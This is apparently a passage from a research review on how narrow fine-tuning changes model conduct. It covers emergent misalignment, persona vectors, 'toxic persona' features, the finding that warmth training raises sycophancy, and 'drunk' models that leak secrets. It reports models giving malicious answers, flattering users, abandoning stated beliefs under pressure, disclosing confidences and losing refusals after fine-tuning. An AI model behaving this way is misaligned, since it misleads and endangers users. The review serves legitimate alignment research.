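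*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* measures misalignment with eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. Under the scoring rule in the paper's supplement, GPT-4o rates each answer from 0 to 100 for agreement with human values and, separately, for coherence. The team discards answers with a coherence score below 50 and counts the rest as misaligned if their alignment score is below 30. The results are sensitive to these cut-offs. Under this rule, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time and the original 0%. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for the smaller GPT-4o-mini. The rate also depends on the questions. On a wider set of 48 preregistered questions, GPT-4o's rate was 6%, as Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*.

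Two controls help isolate the cause. In the first, the team trained models in much the same way on secure code, and these models did not become misaligned, which rules out coding data in general as the cause. In the second, they kept the insecure code but changed the user's message to ask explicitly for vulnerable code, for instance for teaching. These models did not become broadly misaligned either, although they had learned to reproduce the same programs. Betley and colleagues concluded that the effect depends on the intent the training data seems to reveal in the assistant. An assistant of good character could give a teacher an example of insecure code, but it would not slip a flaw into the work of a user who asked for working code.

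A third comparison bears on the first view, that safety depends on a small and easily disturbed part of the model. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned other models to comply with harmful requests. These "jailbroken" models stopped refusing but did not show the same malice in answer to harmless questions. The insecure-code models showed that malice but usually still refused openly harmful requests. Losing the habit of refusal and acquiring malice are therefore different changes, and a single quantity, such as the overall health of the model's safety training, can't explain both.

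Emergent misalignment can also occur in a model that has had no safety training, which would be expected if the characters come from pretraining. The researchers fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which had only been pretrained, on the insecure code. This model answered every question with code, so they embedded the questions in a template for a web application and raised the coherence cut-off to 95. It gave misaligned answers more often than the version that had been trained as an assistant, although the researchers advise caution about the absolute rates because some of the malicious answers were insecure code.

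It is less clear whether skill survived. The *Nature* paper reports no general capability scores for these models. The only statement about their general capability is in the published referee reports and replies, *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, where the authors told a referee that the models showed no noticeable downgrade in capabilities or knowledge. The coherence score doesn't show whether skill survived either, because the judge's instructions allow a completely incorrect answer to score 100.

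### How researchers find a persona direction and use it

If a model represents characters internally, researchers should be able to find those representations and manipulate them. As a model processes text, it keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token, and every layer takes this list as input and adds to it. A persona direction is a direction in the space of these lists, and the activation along it tracks a character trait.

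Runjin Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced one way of finding such directions, called persona vectors, in 2025. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe the procedure and adapt it. To find a vector for evil, researchers write one instruction that brings out the trait and one that suppresses it, and have the model answer the same questions under each. A judge model discards answers that are incoherent or fail to express the intended character. The researchers then record the residual stream at one layer, average it over the words of the remaining answers, and subtract:

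$$v=\bar h^{+}-\bar h^{-}$$

Here $\bar h^{+}$ is the average under the instruction to be evil, and $\bar h^{-}$ is the average under the opposite instruction. Anything the two sets of answers share, such as the topic, should mostly cancel out.

Researchers can measure a trait by how far the model's activity extends along the vector. They can also change the trait by steering, which means adding a multiple of *v* to the residual stream while the model writes, without changing the weights. Chen's team found vectors for evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. According to Marks and colleagues, prompts and training data can shift a model along the same vectors. They take this as a sign that fine-tuning does something similar to telling the model which part to play.

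OpenAI's method in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) doesn't require researchers to choose a trait in advance. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild the model's activity from a large dictionary of directions, called features, using only a few at a time. Wang and colleagues trained one with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activity over pretraining text. They then fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, and looked for features that had become more active on 44 test questions. From the thousand most promising, they picked the ten that most strongly produced misalignment when added to the original model, while keeping incoherent answers at or below 10%.

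The strongest of the ten features responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text and, in chat data, to prompts that tell a model to play an unrestricted persona. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models less misaligned. The change in its activity separated all the misaligned models they examined from all the well-behaved ones. Its activity rose even when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the models still scored zero for misalignment at that level.

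The researchers propose that training strengthens whatever makes the target answers more probable. A feature for a toxic character makes bad car advice more probable, so training on bad car advice strengthens it. The same feature also affects what the model writes about money and marriage, so the bad behaviour spreads. Their experiments with reinforcement learning support this. They rewarded o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, for giving incorrect answers, and it too became broadly misaligned. Rewards are single numbers and contain far less information than written examples, which suggests that the training strengthened something already in the model. Some of the resulting models referred to a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

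Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. In Google's Gemma 3 27B, adding a single feature produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with a maximum of 35% after fine-tuning on harmful advice. Adding features picked at random from those that had also shifted during fine-tuning had almost no effect. But the method is far from reliable for finding causes. The team chose 126 features because their descriptions suggested jailbreaks, mockery, manipulation and the like, and only 25 of them produced misalignment. The size of a feature's shift during fine-tuning did not predict the strength of its effect when added, and some of the features that best produced misalignment could not be used to remove it consistently.

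The search is also biased toward features that existed before fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues built their dictionary from activity on pretraining text, so it can mainly reveal such features. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison identifies only existing features that became stronger or weaker, and would miss new ones. Marks and colleagues similarly say of their own evidence that representations that carry over from pretraining may simply be the ones that current tools read best.

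### Removing the subspace during training

Nadaf, an independent researcher, tested whether a model needs such a structure to become misaligned. Nadaf first extracted the structure from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, before any harmful fine-tuning. The method is stricter than the usual one because it keeps the text constant. The model wrote an answer under a neutral instruction, then read that answer twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after an instruction describing the same speaker as carefully cautious. Because the answer is identical both times, any difference in the model's activity must come from the description of the speaker.

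Nadaf did this for four subjects, including medicine, sport and code, and kept the four most important directions of difference for each, which together form a subspace. On a scale from 0 to 1, the subspaces for different subjects overlapped by 0.51 on average. Two random subspaces of this size would overlap by about 0.0008, because this model's residual stream has 5,120 dimensions. The model seems to represent a reckless doctor and a reckless programmer in partly the same way. A similar analysis of writing style gave a different set of directions, with some overlap.

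In the central experiment, Nadaf fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing the subspace from its activity at every step. If the columns of *V* are perpendicular directions of length one that span the subspace, the operation is

$$h' = h-VV^{\top}h .$$

The second term is the part of the activity *h* that lies within the subspace, so subtracting it stops the model from using those directions. Ordinary fine-tuning made 27.7% of the answers broadly misaligned. With the subspace removed, the rate fell to 0.0%, with no misaligned answers to any of the 83 groups of test questions. Removing a random subspace with the same number of directions left the rate at 27.5%.

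Nadaf also added the structure to the activity of the original model, which had received no harmful training. As the dose increased, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0.0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and finally 45.4%. At least 98% of answers remained coherent at every dose. A random vector of the same size had no effect at any dose. In this model, then, adding the structure is enough to produce misalignment, which can be prevented by blocking the structure during training.

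A serious complication for the removal result is that the model trained without the subspace also failed to learn the bad advice in its own training data. Nadaf's measure of how well it had learned that advice fell from 0.902 to 0.000. The experiment was meant to stop bad advice from spreading to other subjects, but it may have done so only by stopping the model from learning to give bad advice in the first place. Nadaf suggests this may be because being a reckless adviser on one subject is already part of the general disposition. This is plausible, but the measure can't confirm it, because it comes from the same alignment scores as the main result.

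The random control is also weaker than it sounds, because a few random directions out of 5,120 hold on average only a tiny share of a model's activity, so removing them would leave almost any behaviour intact. Nadaf did not run the better control of removing directions that the model uses just as heavily for something else. Nadaf did test one alternative explanation. The subspace overlaps with a direction associated with being an AI assistant, so removing it might have disrupted assistant behaviour in general. But misalignment still fell to zero when Nadaf excluded the overlapping part and removed only the rest of the subspace.

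Removing the subspace was much less effective after training. Removing it from an already misaligned model as the model wrote its answers reduced misalignment by only 36%. Either the model had other ways to produce the same behaviour or the later removal was too weak. The type of intervention also mattered. In a study by Lyndon Drake and Zandi Eberstadt that Nadaf cites, removing a persona direction during training reduced misalignment in two other sizes of Qwen. But in one of their models, pushing the activity away from the direction during training raised misalignment from 24% to 51%.

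The main limitation on the question of skill is that Nadaf did not test the general capabilities of the model trained without the subspace. The experiment can't distinguish removing misalignment from removing the ability to represent any character. It also can't show that the misaligned model had kept its skills.

### Directions that form early in pretraining

Nadaf extracted the subspace from a model that had already been trained as an assistant, so the structure might have come from the assistant training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues looked for persona vectors earlier in training, using 17 of the checkpoints released from throughout the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B, an open model. A purely pretrained model doesn't reliably follow instructions such as "be evil", so they wrote descriptions of a character called Alex, who either means harm or doesn't, and had the model continue the story.

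They could extract working vectors as early as 0.22% of the way through pretraining. Before that point the model's text was too incoherent for the method, so the directions may have formed even earlier. Adding an early checkpoint's vector for evil, sycophancy or rudeness to the finished assistant made its answers more evil, sycophantic or rude. A smaller analysis of Apertus-8B, an open multilingual model, gave similar results.

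The vectors did change as pretraining went on. Their cosine similarity to the final versions began at about 0.3. This measure is 1 for identical directions and close to 0 for unrelated ones in a space this large. The traits also developed at different speeds. The effect of the evil vector levelled off early, while the effect of the humour vector had barely emerged by the end of pretraining.

This is good evidence for the first half of the persona selection model, that pretraining supplies the traits. It also covers sycophancy and tone, which the measurements of refusal left out. It is less direct evidence for the second half, because the team steered the models rather than fine-tuning them on bad data. An early direction for evil may not be the one that fine-tuning on insecure code later strengthens.

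### A character or a shared cause?

A direction that controls several behaviours is, by definition, a shared cause of them, but that doesn't show that the cause is a character. A referee for *Nature* pointed out that earlier research had found a single direction that controls refusal across many topics, and no one thinks refusal is a character. Betley and colleagues replied that refusal and emergent misalignment are different phenomena, and their jailbroken models support this. But the refusal example still shows that a single direction can control behaviour across many topics without being a character.

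The idea of a character also predicts that traits should appear together, but the results are mixed. Wang and colleagues found that adding the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while adding a feature for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors. Different training sets led to different patterns of misbehaviour, none of which matched the pattern of any single feature. Several of the ten strongest features look more like tones or genres than people, including understatement, scathing reviews and first-person narrative. Each dataset could be bringing out a different blend of characters, but the idea of a character predicts very little if every new pattern of behaviour counts as a new blend.

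A more demanding test is whether the effect of fine-tuning depends on what the data implies about the speaker. The best-known example is the insecure code that users had asked for, but the referee proposed a simpler explanation. A request for vulnerable code is a strong cue, and the model may learn to write insecure code only when that cue is present. This could explain why its behaviour doesn't change elsewhere, without assuming that it infers anyone's motives. A control that separates the two explanations would need an equally distinctive cue that doesn't excuse the behaviour.

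Nadaf ran a similar experiment. Adding a framing that made the bad behaviour unsurprising reduced the push towards misalignment in the first training step, while a scrambled text of the same length had only about a tenth of the effect. This favours the character view, but Nadaf did not train the models further to see whether the difference lasted. Another of Nadaf's experiments, which used full training, gave a contrary result. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for those trained on the same code with an educational framing. The contrast that Betley and colleagues found in GPT-4o was therefore absent or reversed in this smaller model. The comparison is not decisive at such low rates, but the claim that models infer intent now depends heavily on results from a few large models.

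The format of the question or answer also affects how misaligned the model is, which a simple change of character does not easily explain. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on number sequences written by a copy of the model that had been told to be evil. Many of the sequences contained numbers such as 666. The resulting model was most misaligned when the test questions resembled the training data in structure. Models trained on insecure code likewise gave more misaligned answers when asked to reply in the form of code. If training had simply given the model a malicious character, that character would presumably show in prose as well. The model may take on the new character only in certain settings, or the training may have tied bad behaviour to a format.

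Vetter and colleagues looked for the kind of text that might have created the features. They searched a million web pages for those that most strongly activated the features, and found stories about villains, accounts of domination, and much sarcastic commentary. If such pages formed the misaligned characters, training an assistant to reproduce them might bring those characters out, but it did not do so reliably. Even when the team turned the pages into answers to suitable questions, the highest rate of misaligned answers from any model was 4.6%, and 32% of that model's answers were incoherent. After training on new questions and answers that another model wrote, inspired by the same pages, Gemma 3 gave misaligned answers 10.4% of the time, and fewer than 10% of its answers were incoherent. Similar material inspired by random pages produced a misalignment rate of 4.0%.

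So the villainous content had some effect, but little in its original wording. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches an existing persona to the role of assistant, and that a villain's monologue does this less well than a bad answer written in an assistant's style. That would fit the persona selection model, in which the data has to be evidence about the Assistant in particular. But a poor match between web prose and what the model normally writes might explain the weak effect just as well.

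This view has more trouble explaining why training on harmless data can weaken refusal. A cautious assistant and a reckless one would both answer a request for a banana bread recipe, so each ratio in the formula for updating the odds is close to 1, and thousands of such examples should leave the odds between the two characters unchanged. Yet Qi and colleagues, and later Guo and colleagues, found that training on everyday instructions could remove much of a model's tendency to refuse. A defender of the view could reply that the style of these answers resembles that of a less careful assistant. Without evidence for this, the better explanation is that refusal is sensitive to small changes in the weights.

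Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their model is. In one experiment, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message about a coin toss. Heads would give the model a task it likes, and tails a request to help poison a city's water. The model completed the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, whereas the version with only pretraining was usually close to even on similar tests. The later training had therefore affected the text the model wrote for the user as well as the Assistant's own lines. They also discuss mistakes that no ordinary person would make, such as denying that 3 + 5 = 8 and then affirming it. They suggest that the model is trying to portray a consistent character and failing. That may be right, but an account that can explain unlikely behaviour as a failed portrayal is hard to refute.

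The best evidence for characters in particular comes from behaviours linked only by the sort of person who would show them, such as using old bird names and saying there are 38 US states. A general feature for badness can't explain that pair. The experiments on emergent misalignment show only that a few directions already present in the model help cause many kinds of bad behaviour. It is not yet known whether these directions together form a character.

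The claim that every character has access to the same skills has been tested least, and there is some evidence against it. Vetter and colleagues cite earlier work in which telling a model to adopt a persona changed its task performance as well as its refusal rate. A direct test would be to add the toxic persona feature to a model strongly enough to make it malicious, then give it standard math and coding tests. If its scores held, the same skills would be available to both characters. If they fell, researchers would still have to find out whether the model had become less able or was playing someone who gives wrong answers.

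## Third view: training one trait moves the traits that go with it

On a third view, fine-tuning a model for one trait also changes other traits that usually come with it, either in the text the model learned from or in the replies that people rated highly. In human conversation, for example, kind words often come with agreement, so training a model to sound kind may also teach it to give way to users, even if no training example shows it giving way. The model could then start to flatter its users without any damage to its safeguards and without taking on a new character. It keeps its skill at algebra because that skill has little to do with kindness.

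### How one trait can move another

People often soften hard truths or tell white lies to protect a relationship. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) start from this observation in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They hypothesise that warm language and accommodating behaviour occur together in the human text that models learn from, so a model that learns to write more warmly will also become more accommodating.

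Human raters could create the same link through reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the scores come from a reward model that has learned to predict people's preferences. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this makes a model agree with false beliefs more often. If the original model gives reply *y* to prompt *x* with probability π(*y*|*x*), the ideal result of the training is

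$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z_x},$$

where *r* is the reply's score, β is how hard the training pushes, and $Z_x$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Let *g* be any trait of a reply, for instance 1 if it endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. The average of *g* then changes by

$$\mathbb{E}_\beta[g]-\mathbb{E}[g]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(g,e^{\beta r}\big)}{Z_x}\approx\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(g,r)\quad\text{for small }\beta .$$

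The covariance is over the original model's replies. For a yes-or-no trait that starts with probability *p*, Cov(*g*, *r*) is *p*(1 − *p*) times the difference in average score between replies that have the trait and replies that lack it. So under gentle training, agreement rises if agreeing replies score higher on average than corrections.

The theorem holds for any score, so *r* could measure warmth alone. Suppose a model agrees with a certain false belief 20% of the time and corrects it otherwise, and its agreeing replies all score one point higher for warmth than its corrections. With β = 1, training for warmth multiplies the odds of agreement by *e*, or about 2.7, so the model now agrees about 40% of the time, even though *r* doesn't reward agreement itself.

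The formula may also explain why skill survives. If a model's right answers to an arithmetic problem are no warmer than its wrong ones, the covariance between warmth and correctness is zero, and training for warmth does not change its accuracy. Accuracy also changes little where the model almost always gives the same answer, because *p*(1 − *p*) is close to zero. Accuracy is most at risk on questions where the model's answers already vary and the true answer is unwelcome.

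This proof covers an idealised form of reward training. Supervised fine-tuning on warm examples also makes warm replies more probable, but not necessarily in the same proportions. The proof also assumes the correlation. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a questionnaire for rating AI replies, provides some evidence for it. The more sycophantic people found a reply, the more empathetic and agreeable they tended to find it, even though nobody had trained the models specifically for warmth. But these ratings are readers' impressions, and some readers may experience flattery as empathy.

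### The warmth experiment

Ibrahim and colleagues tested the idea on Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o. They took 1,617 conversations, with 3,667 replies in total, from ShareGPT, a public collection of chats donated by ChatGPT users. They had GPT-4o rewrite each reply in a warmer style, instructed it to preserve the meaning and facts, and compared 50 of the rewrites with the originals to check that it had. They then fine-tuned each model on the warm replies for two passes, using LoRA for the four open models and OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-4o.

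The tests used 500 questions each from TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MedQA (medicine), plus 125 questions about conspiracy theories. The models answered in free text, as they would in a chat, and GPT-4o marked the answers against a key. The researchers also asked every question in altered forms, adding a sentence in which the user expressed a feeling (such as sadness, anger or closeness to the model), a false belief about the answer, or both.

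Training for warmth raised the error rate on unaltered questions by an average of 7.43 percentage points. The increase was 8.6 points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The warm models' error rate was 11.9 points higher than the originals' when the user expressed sadness and 11 points higher when the user stated a false belief, but only 5.2 points higher when the user expressed admiration for the model.

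The abstract, however, gives error rates 10 to 30 points higher. The tables in the study's preprint, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, help explain the difference. They list the gap in error rate for each model and each form of the question, averaged over the four tests. The gaps run from 0.25 points, for Llama-8b on unaltered questions, to 27.5 points, for Qwen-32b when a sad user states a false belief. About a third are 10 points or more, nearly all of them from Mistral-Small and Qwen-32b. GPT-4o's are all below 9. "10 to 30" therefore describes the worse combinations of model and message, and the average of 7.43 is a better guide to the usual effect.

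This table uses the preprint's figures. The first three columns of numbers show the rise in errors in percentage points. The last two show scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, before and after warm training.

| Model | Unaltered question | False belief | Sad user with false belief | MMLU (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8b | 0.3 | 5.2 | 15.1 | 63.8 → 55.2 | 77.1 → 75.2 |
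| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 13.4 | 13.9 | 70.5 → 70.5 | 84.9 → 82.2 |
| Qwen-32b | 9.7 | 13.2 | 27.5 | 81.7 → 82.9 | 86.3 → 86.4 |
| Llama-70b | 4.8 | 4.5 | 10.2 | 83.4 → 83.3 | 89.3 → 88.9 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 6.8 | 6.9 | 84.3 → 82.2 | 85.9 → 86.7 |

### Four checks on the cause

The two right-hand columns come from the first of four checks that the team ran to rule out other explanations. MMLU and GSM8K scores barely changed, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on MMLU. All five models also refused harmful requests about as often as before, partly because the team had included refusals in about a sixth of the training conversations so that the models would not unlearn refusing. GPT-4o had rewritten these refusals warmly, like the rest of the training data.

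Warm replies were also shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877, and shorter replies contained slightly more errors. The second check adjusted for length, which lowered the effect of warm training only slightly, from 7.43 points to 6.99.

The third and most important check was to fine-tune Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, and were significantly lower than the warm models' in 79% of the conditions. So fine-tuning on these conversations does not by itself make the models less accurate. According to the preprint, GPT-4o produced the cold replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones. Any factual mistakes it had introduced while adding warmth should therefore have carried over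 to the cold replies, so such mistakes are unlikely to explain the warm models' higher error rates.

But the cold models are an imperfect control, because cold isn't the same as neutral. A terse, factual style may itself improve answers, and Llama-70b's accuracy on unaltered questions did rise by 7 points after cold training. If so, comparing warm models with cold ones overstates the harm from warmth. A third set of models trained on the original, unaltered replies would have been the best comparison, but the team did not include one. The team also left the two smaller models out of this check and trained the cold GPT-4o at a lower learning rate than the warm one, so those two differ in more than tone.

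For the fourth check, the researchers put the warmth instructions in the system prompt of Llama-70b, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o instead of changing the weights. The effects were smaller and less consistent. In the preprint's tables, Qwen-32b lost 4 points of accuracy on unaltered questions and 9 when the user stated a false belief, but Llama-70b gained 4 points on unaltered questions.

### Lost skill or changed conduct?

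The main objection is that the warm models also made more mistakes on plain trivia and medical questions, where the user expressed no false belief and needed no consoling. If warm training only made models more accommodating, their accuracy on these questions should have stayed the same. The extra errors could mean that the models had lost some knowledge, in which case the study would be a poor example of conduct changing while skill survives.

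Ibrahim and colleagues answer part of this with their design. Each model answers the same question with and without the user's false belief, so a question it gets wrong both times cancels out, leaving the effect of the belief itself. This is a sound way to separate sycophancy from ignorance, but it also shrinks the result. In the preprint's analysis, warm training added 7.6 points of error without a false belief and 11.0 with one, so only 3.4 points are extra sycophancy. Even those could come from weaker knowledge, since a model with less confidence in the right answer should be easier to sway.

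Their wider answer is that the general tests rule out a broad loss of ability, and that warm training changes how models trade accuracy against other aims in open conversation. The general tests are less decisive than this suggests, because they used multiple-choice questions and maths problems, with less randomness in the models' output, while the factual tests used free conversation. A model could recognise the right answer in a list of four but fail to recall it unprompted.

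Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) make the most direct challenge in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, which adds the missing control. They rebuilt the ShareGPT dataset at about ten times the size, with 15,870 conversations, and trained three models, each with about eight billion weights, on three versions of it. One version kept ChatGPT's original replies, one made them all warm, and one varied the tone by subject. Training on the original replies often lowered scores as much as training on the warm ones, or more. Llama's GSM8K score fell from 39% to 25% after training on the originals but was 41% after training on the warm version. Its TruthfulQA score fell from 74% to 65% with either version. Shi and colleagues attribute the declines to distribution shift, a mismatch between the long chats the models trained on and the short factual questions in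 the tests.

This shows that training on chat logs can make small models less accurate without any added warmth. It doesn't show that the same thing happened in the Oxford study, where three larger models trained on far fewer conversations and lost almost no accuracy when the replies were cold. The control is also flawed, because ChatGPT wrote the unaltered replies in or before 2023 and the other two versions are later rewrites, so part of the difference may come from the quality of the writing.

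The control also provided little evidence about sycophancy. On the test that Shi and colleagues used, the three models already sided with the user more than 90% of the time before any fine-tuning, so there was little room for warmth to make them more sycophantic.

A second experiment in the same paper suggests that warmth plays a larger role than the paper's title implies. Shi and colleagues built a smaller dataset of 4,803 examples that matched the subjects of the tests, and had GPT-4o answer the same prompts either warmly throughout or in a tone suited to the subject. This time, warm training reduced skill only slightly, with GSM8K scores falling by at most 4 points. But all three models became less honest on MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise states as its belief. Scores fell from 50% to 27% in Llama, from 31% to 22% in Qwen and from 68% to 55in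 DeepSeek. With the varied tone, they were 42%, 51% and 62% respectively. MASK has only 125 items here, so the DeepSeek difference could be noise. The varied-tone data also included firm replies to users who pressed a wrong opinion, which probably taught honesty directly. Still, skill stayed mostly intact while honesty fell, which is close to what the third view predicts.

Two findings in the Oxford data also point to changed conduct rather than lost knowledge. First, the warm system prompt lowered Qwen-32b's accuracy, and a prompt can't delete knowledge from the weights. Second, the warm version of Llama-8b was about as accurate as the original on unaltered questions, but its accuracy fell 13 points when the user was sad and stated no false belief. The original's accuracy didn't fall. The extra text probably didn't cause the drop, since a remark that the user was happy or that the question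 was unimportant lowered the warm model's accuracy by only about 3 points. The warm model seems to have retained the answers but failed to give them to sad users.

The preprint reproduces an example from the warm GPT-4o. Asked for the deadliest war in which the United States took no part, the model named the Second World War, even though the same reply included the fact that would have corrected this answer, that the United States had played a significant role in the war.

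The extra errors on unaltered questions remain harder to explain. In Mistral-Small they rose by 15 points, although its MMLU score did not change. Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on MMLU, but its errors on unaltered questions barely rose. This falls short of a double dissociation because the models differ, but it suggests that a general loss of knowledge did not raise the errors. Part of Llama-8b's MMLU loss may come from answering in the wrong format. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, avoided multiple-choice safety tests because warm training makes models worse at answering in the required form.

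The study therefore gives good evidence that warmth changes what a model tells a vulnerable user, and weaker evidence that it makes the model more sycophantic in general. It is still unclear whether the errors on plain questions reflect lost skill. Asking the warm models the same questions both in conversation and as an exam would help settle this.

### Models that write as if drunk

*"Drunk" AI is terrible at keeping secrets* (Markovic, 2026) describes how Anudeex Shetty, Aditya Joshi and Salil Kanhere of UNSW Sydney made five language models write like drunk people. They used three methods: telling the models to answer like a drunk person texting, fine-tuning them on more than 57,000 messages that people had posted while drunk or about being drunk, and using reinforcement learning to reward drunk-sounding text. The altered models were more likely to reveal information given to them in confidence,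 and they refused fewer harmful requests.

This looks like a second case in which changing a model's style also changes its norms. In human writing, sloppy grammar and indiscretion go together, and the models seem to have learned both. But drunk messages also differ from sober ones in what they reveal and recommend, so a model could have learned indiscretion directly from the fine-tuning examples. The warmth study is better evidence because its training data was designed to keep the content of each reply the same. The models that were only instructed to act drunk saw no indiscreet fine-tuning examples, but they might have given away secrets because that is what a drunk character would do.

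### Correlated traits or a new character?

The same doubt applies to the warmth study. GPT-4o's instructions for rewriting the replies described a speaker as well as a tone. It was told to write like the user's "closest and most supportive friend" and to validate the user's feelings. A model trained on the rewritten replies could have learned that warm language goes with deferring to the user, or that it was now playing a devoted friend.

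The persona selection model can explain the Oxford result only if traits are correlated. An honest friend and a flatterer would both give a warm, correct answer to an ordinary question, so the training examples favour warm characters over cold ones but don't favour the flatterer over the honest friend. Warm training would therefore produce more flattery only if flatterers were already more common among the warm characters the model learned in pretraining than among the cold ones. If 10% of cold characters and 40% of warm ones went along with users' false beliefs, a move from cold to warm would raise the rate from 10% to 40%, even if no training example showed this behaviour.

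The two views differ on what cold training should do. If warmth and giving way simply move together, a colder model should give way less and make fewer errors. The persona view doesn't require any improvement, because a cold character might be just as well informed as the original assistant. Cold training improved Llama-70b by 4 to 8 points in every condition but left Qwen-32b and GPT-4o close to where they started. These results count slightly against the simplest version of the third view, though a model that rarely gives way to begin with has little room to improve.

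The third view also predicts that developers can break the link by changing what occurs together in the data. Cheung and Yang tested this with safety instead of accuracy. In their experiment, ordinary warm training made two of four small models answer harmful requests more often, whereas it had not weakened refusals in the Oxford study. Cheung and Yang used a learning rate twenty times as high and made more passes through the data, which may account for the difference. They then rewrote the user's messages in the training data to be blunt and disagreeable, and the assistant's replies to be warm but calming. The resulting models were warmer than the originals and refused harmful requests more often. Cheung and Yang conclude that warmth and compliance are "coupled through data, not through empathy itself".

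The behavioural result supports the paper's explanation, but the measurements of the models' internal activity add little support. The paper estimates one direction for warmth and one for compliance. If θ is the angle between the two, moving a distance *s* along the warmth direction moves the model *s* cos θ along the compliance direction. Before fine-tuning, cos θ was 0.85 in Llama but below 0.08 in the other three models, which is almost no connection. Ordinary warm training then reduced cos θ in every model, although the paper's explanation is that such training strengthens the link. Something other than this simple geometry must connect warmth to compliance in most of these models. The persona view can also explain the behaviour, because an assistant that stays kind to a hostile user without giving in is a different character from one that agrees with everybody.

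Giving models explicit personas produces similar correlations. Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, gave 13 small models 275 characters to play and presented each with opinions to agree or disagree with. In nine of the models, more agreeable characters endorsed the user's opinion more often, with a correlation as high as 0.87 in Llama 3.1 8B. Part of this correlation is true almost by definition, because the agreeableness questionnaire includes items on avoiding conflict. The other four models showed no such pattern, and in one of them, GPT-OSS 20B, the correlation was −0.48. All the models learned from human language, so a link this strong in one and reversed in another must also depend on how each developer trained its model.

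The same study found that playing almost any character made most models less sycophantic than they were as ordinary assistants. Llama 3.1 8B agreed with users 36% of the time as an assistant and 5% on average in character. Shah and colleagues classified the replies by keywords, which may miss agreement that a character expresses in an unusual way. If the drop is real, it fits the idea that raters' preferences have made the default assistant more agreeable than most of the characters a model can play. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic update to GPT-4o and blamed preference signals like these.

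An experiment could separate the two views by holding warmth constant and varying the speaker. One model would train on replies in the voice of a devoted friend and another on equally warm replies in the voice of an exacting doctor, with no disagreement in either set. If both models became equally accommodating, the correlation with warmth would be enough to explain the change. If only the first did, the speaker's character would matter. Ibrahim and colleagues propose a similar approach as a remedy, training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists.

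The third view explains better than the persona view why training on harmless instructions can weaken refusal. In a dataset such as Alpaca, nearly every request receives a helpful answer, so training on it strengthens the habit of answering. Because refusing is the opposite of answering, this can weaken refusal without any change of character. But the traits that occur together in the data can't be the whole explanation, because the same 100 Alpaca examples broke refusal in Guo and colleagues' Llama under full fine-tuning and slightly strengthened it under LoRA.

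## Fourth view: the damage comes from training too long or too hard

The contrast between full fine-tuning and LoRA shows that some of the damage comes from how developers train a model. The fourth view holds that the main cause is training that goes on longer than the task requires or changes the weights in steps that are too large. If so, a developer who stopped sooner or took smaller steps would get a model with the new skill and its old conduct, and the damage would be mostly avoidable.

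### Catastrophic forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting occurs when a neural network loses earlier learning as it trains on something new. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025), which studies safety lost through training on reasoning tasks, traces the idea to work by McCloskey and Cohen in 1989. A network uses the same weights for everything it does, and the fine-tuning loss counts only errors on the new examples, so an update that helps with the new task may disturb an old ability. Later updates will repair the disturbance only if the new examples also require that ability.

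Suppose a company fine-tunes an assistant on worked solutions to maths problems. Nearly every line uses arithmetic, grammar and step-by-step reasoning. If an update makes the model worse at arithmetic, its loss on the next batch goes up, and training corrects the damage. But the data contains no requests for help with a crime and no users who insist on something false. Damage to refusal or candour therefore doesn't affect the loss, and it can build up for as long as the training lasts.

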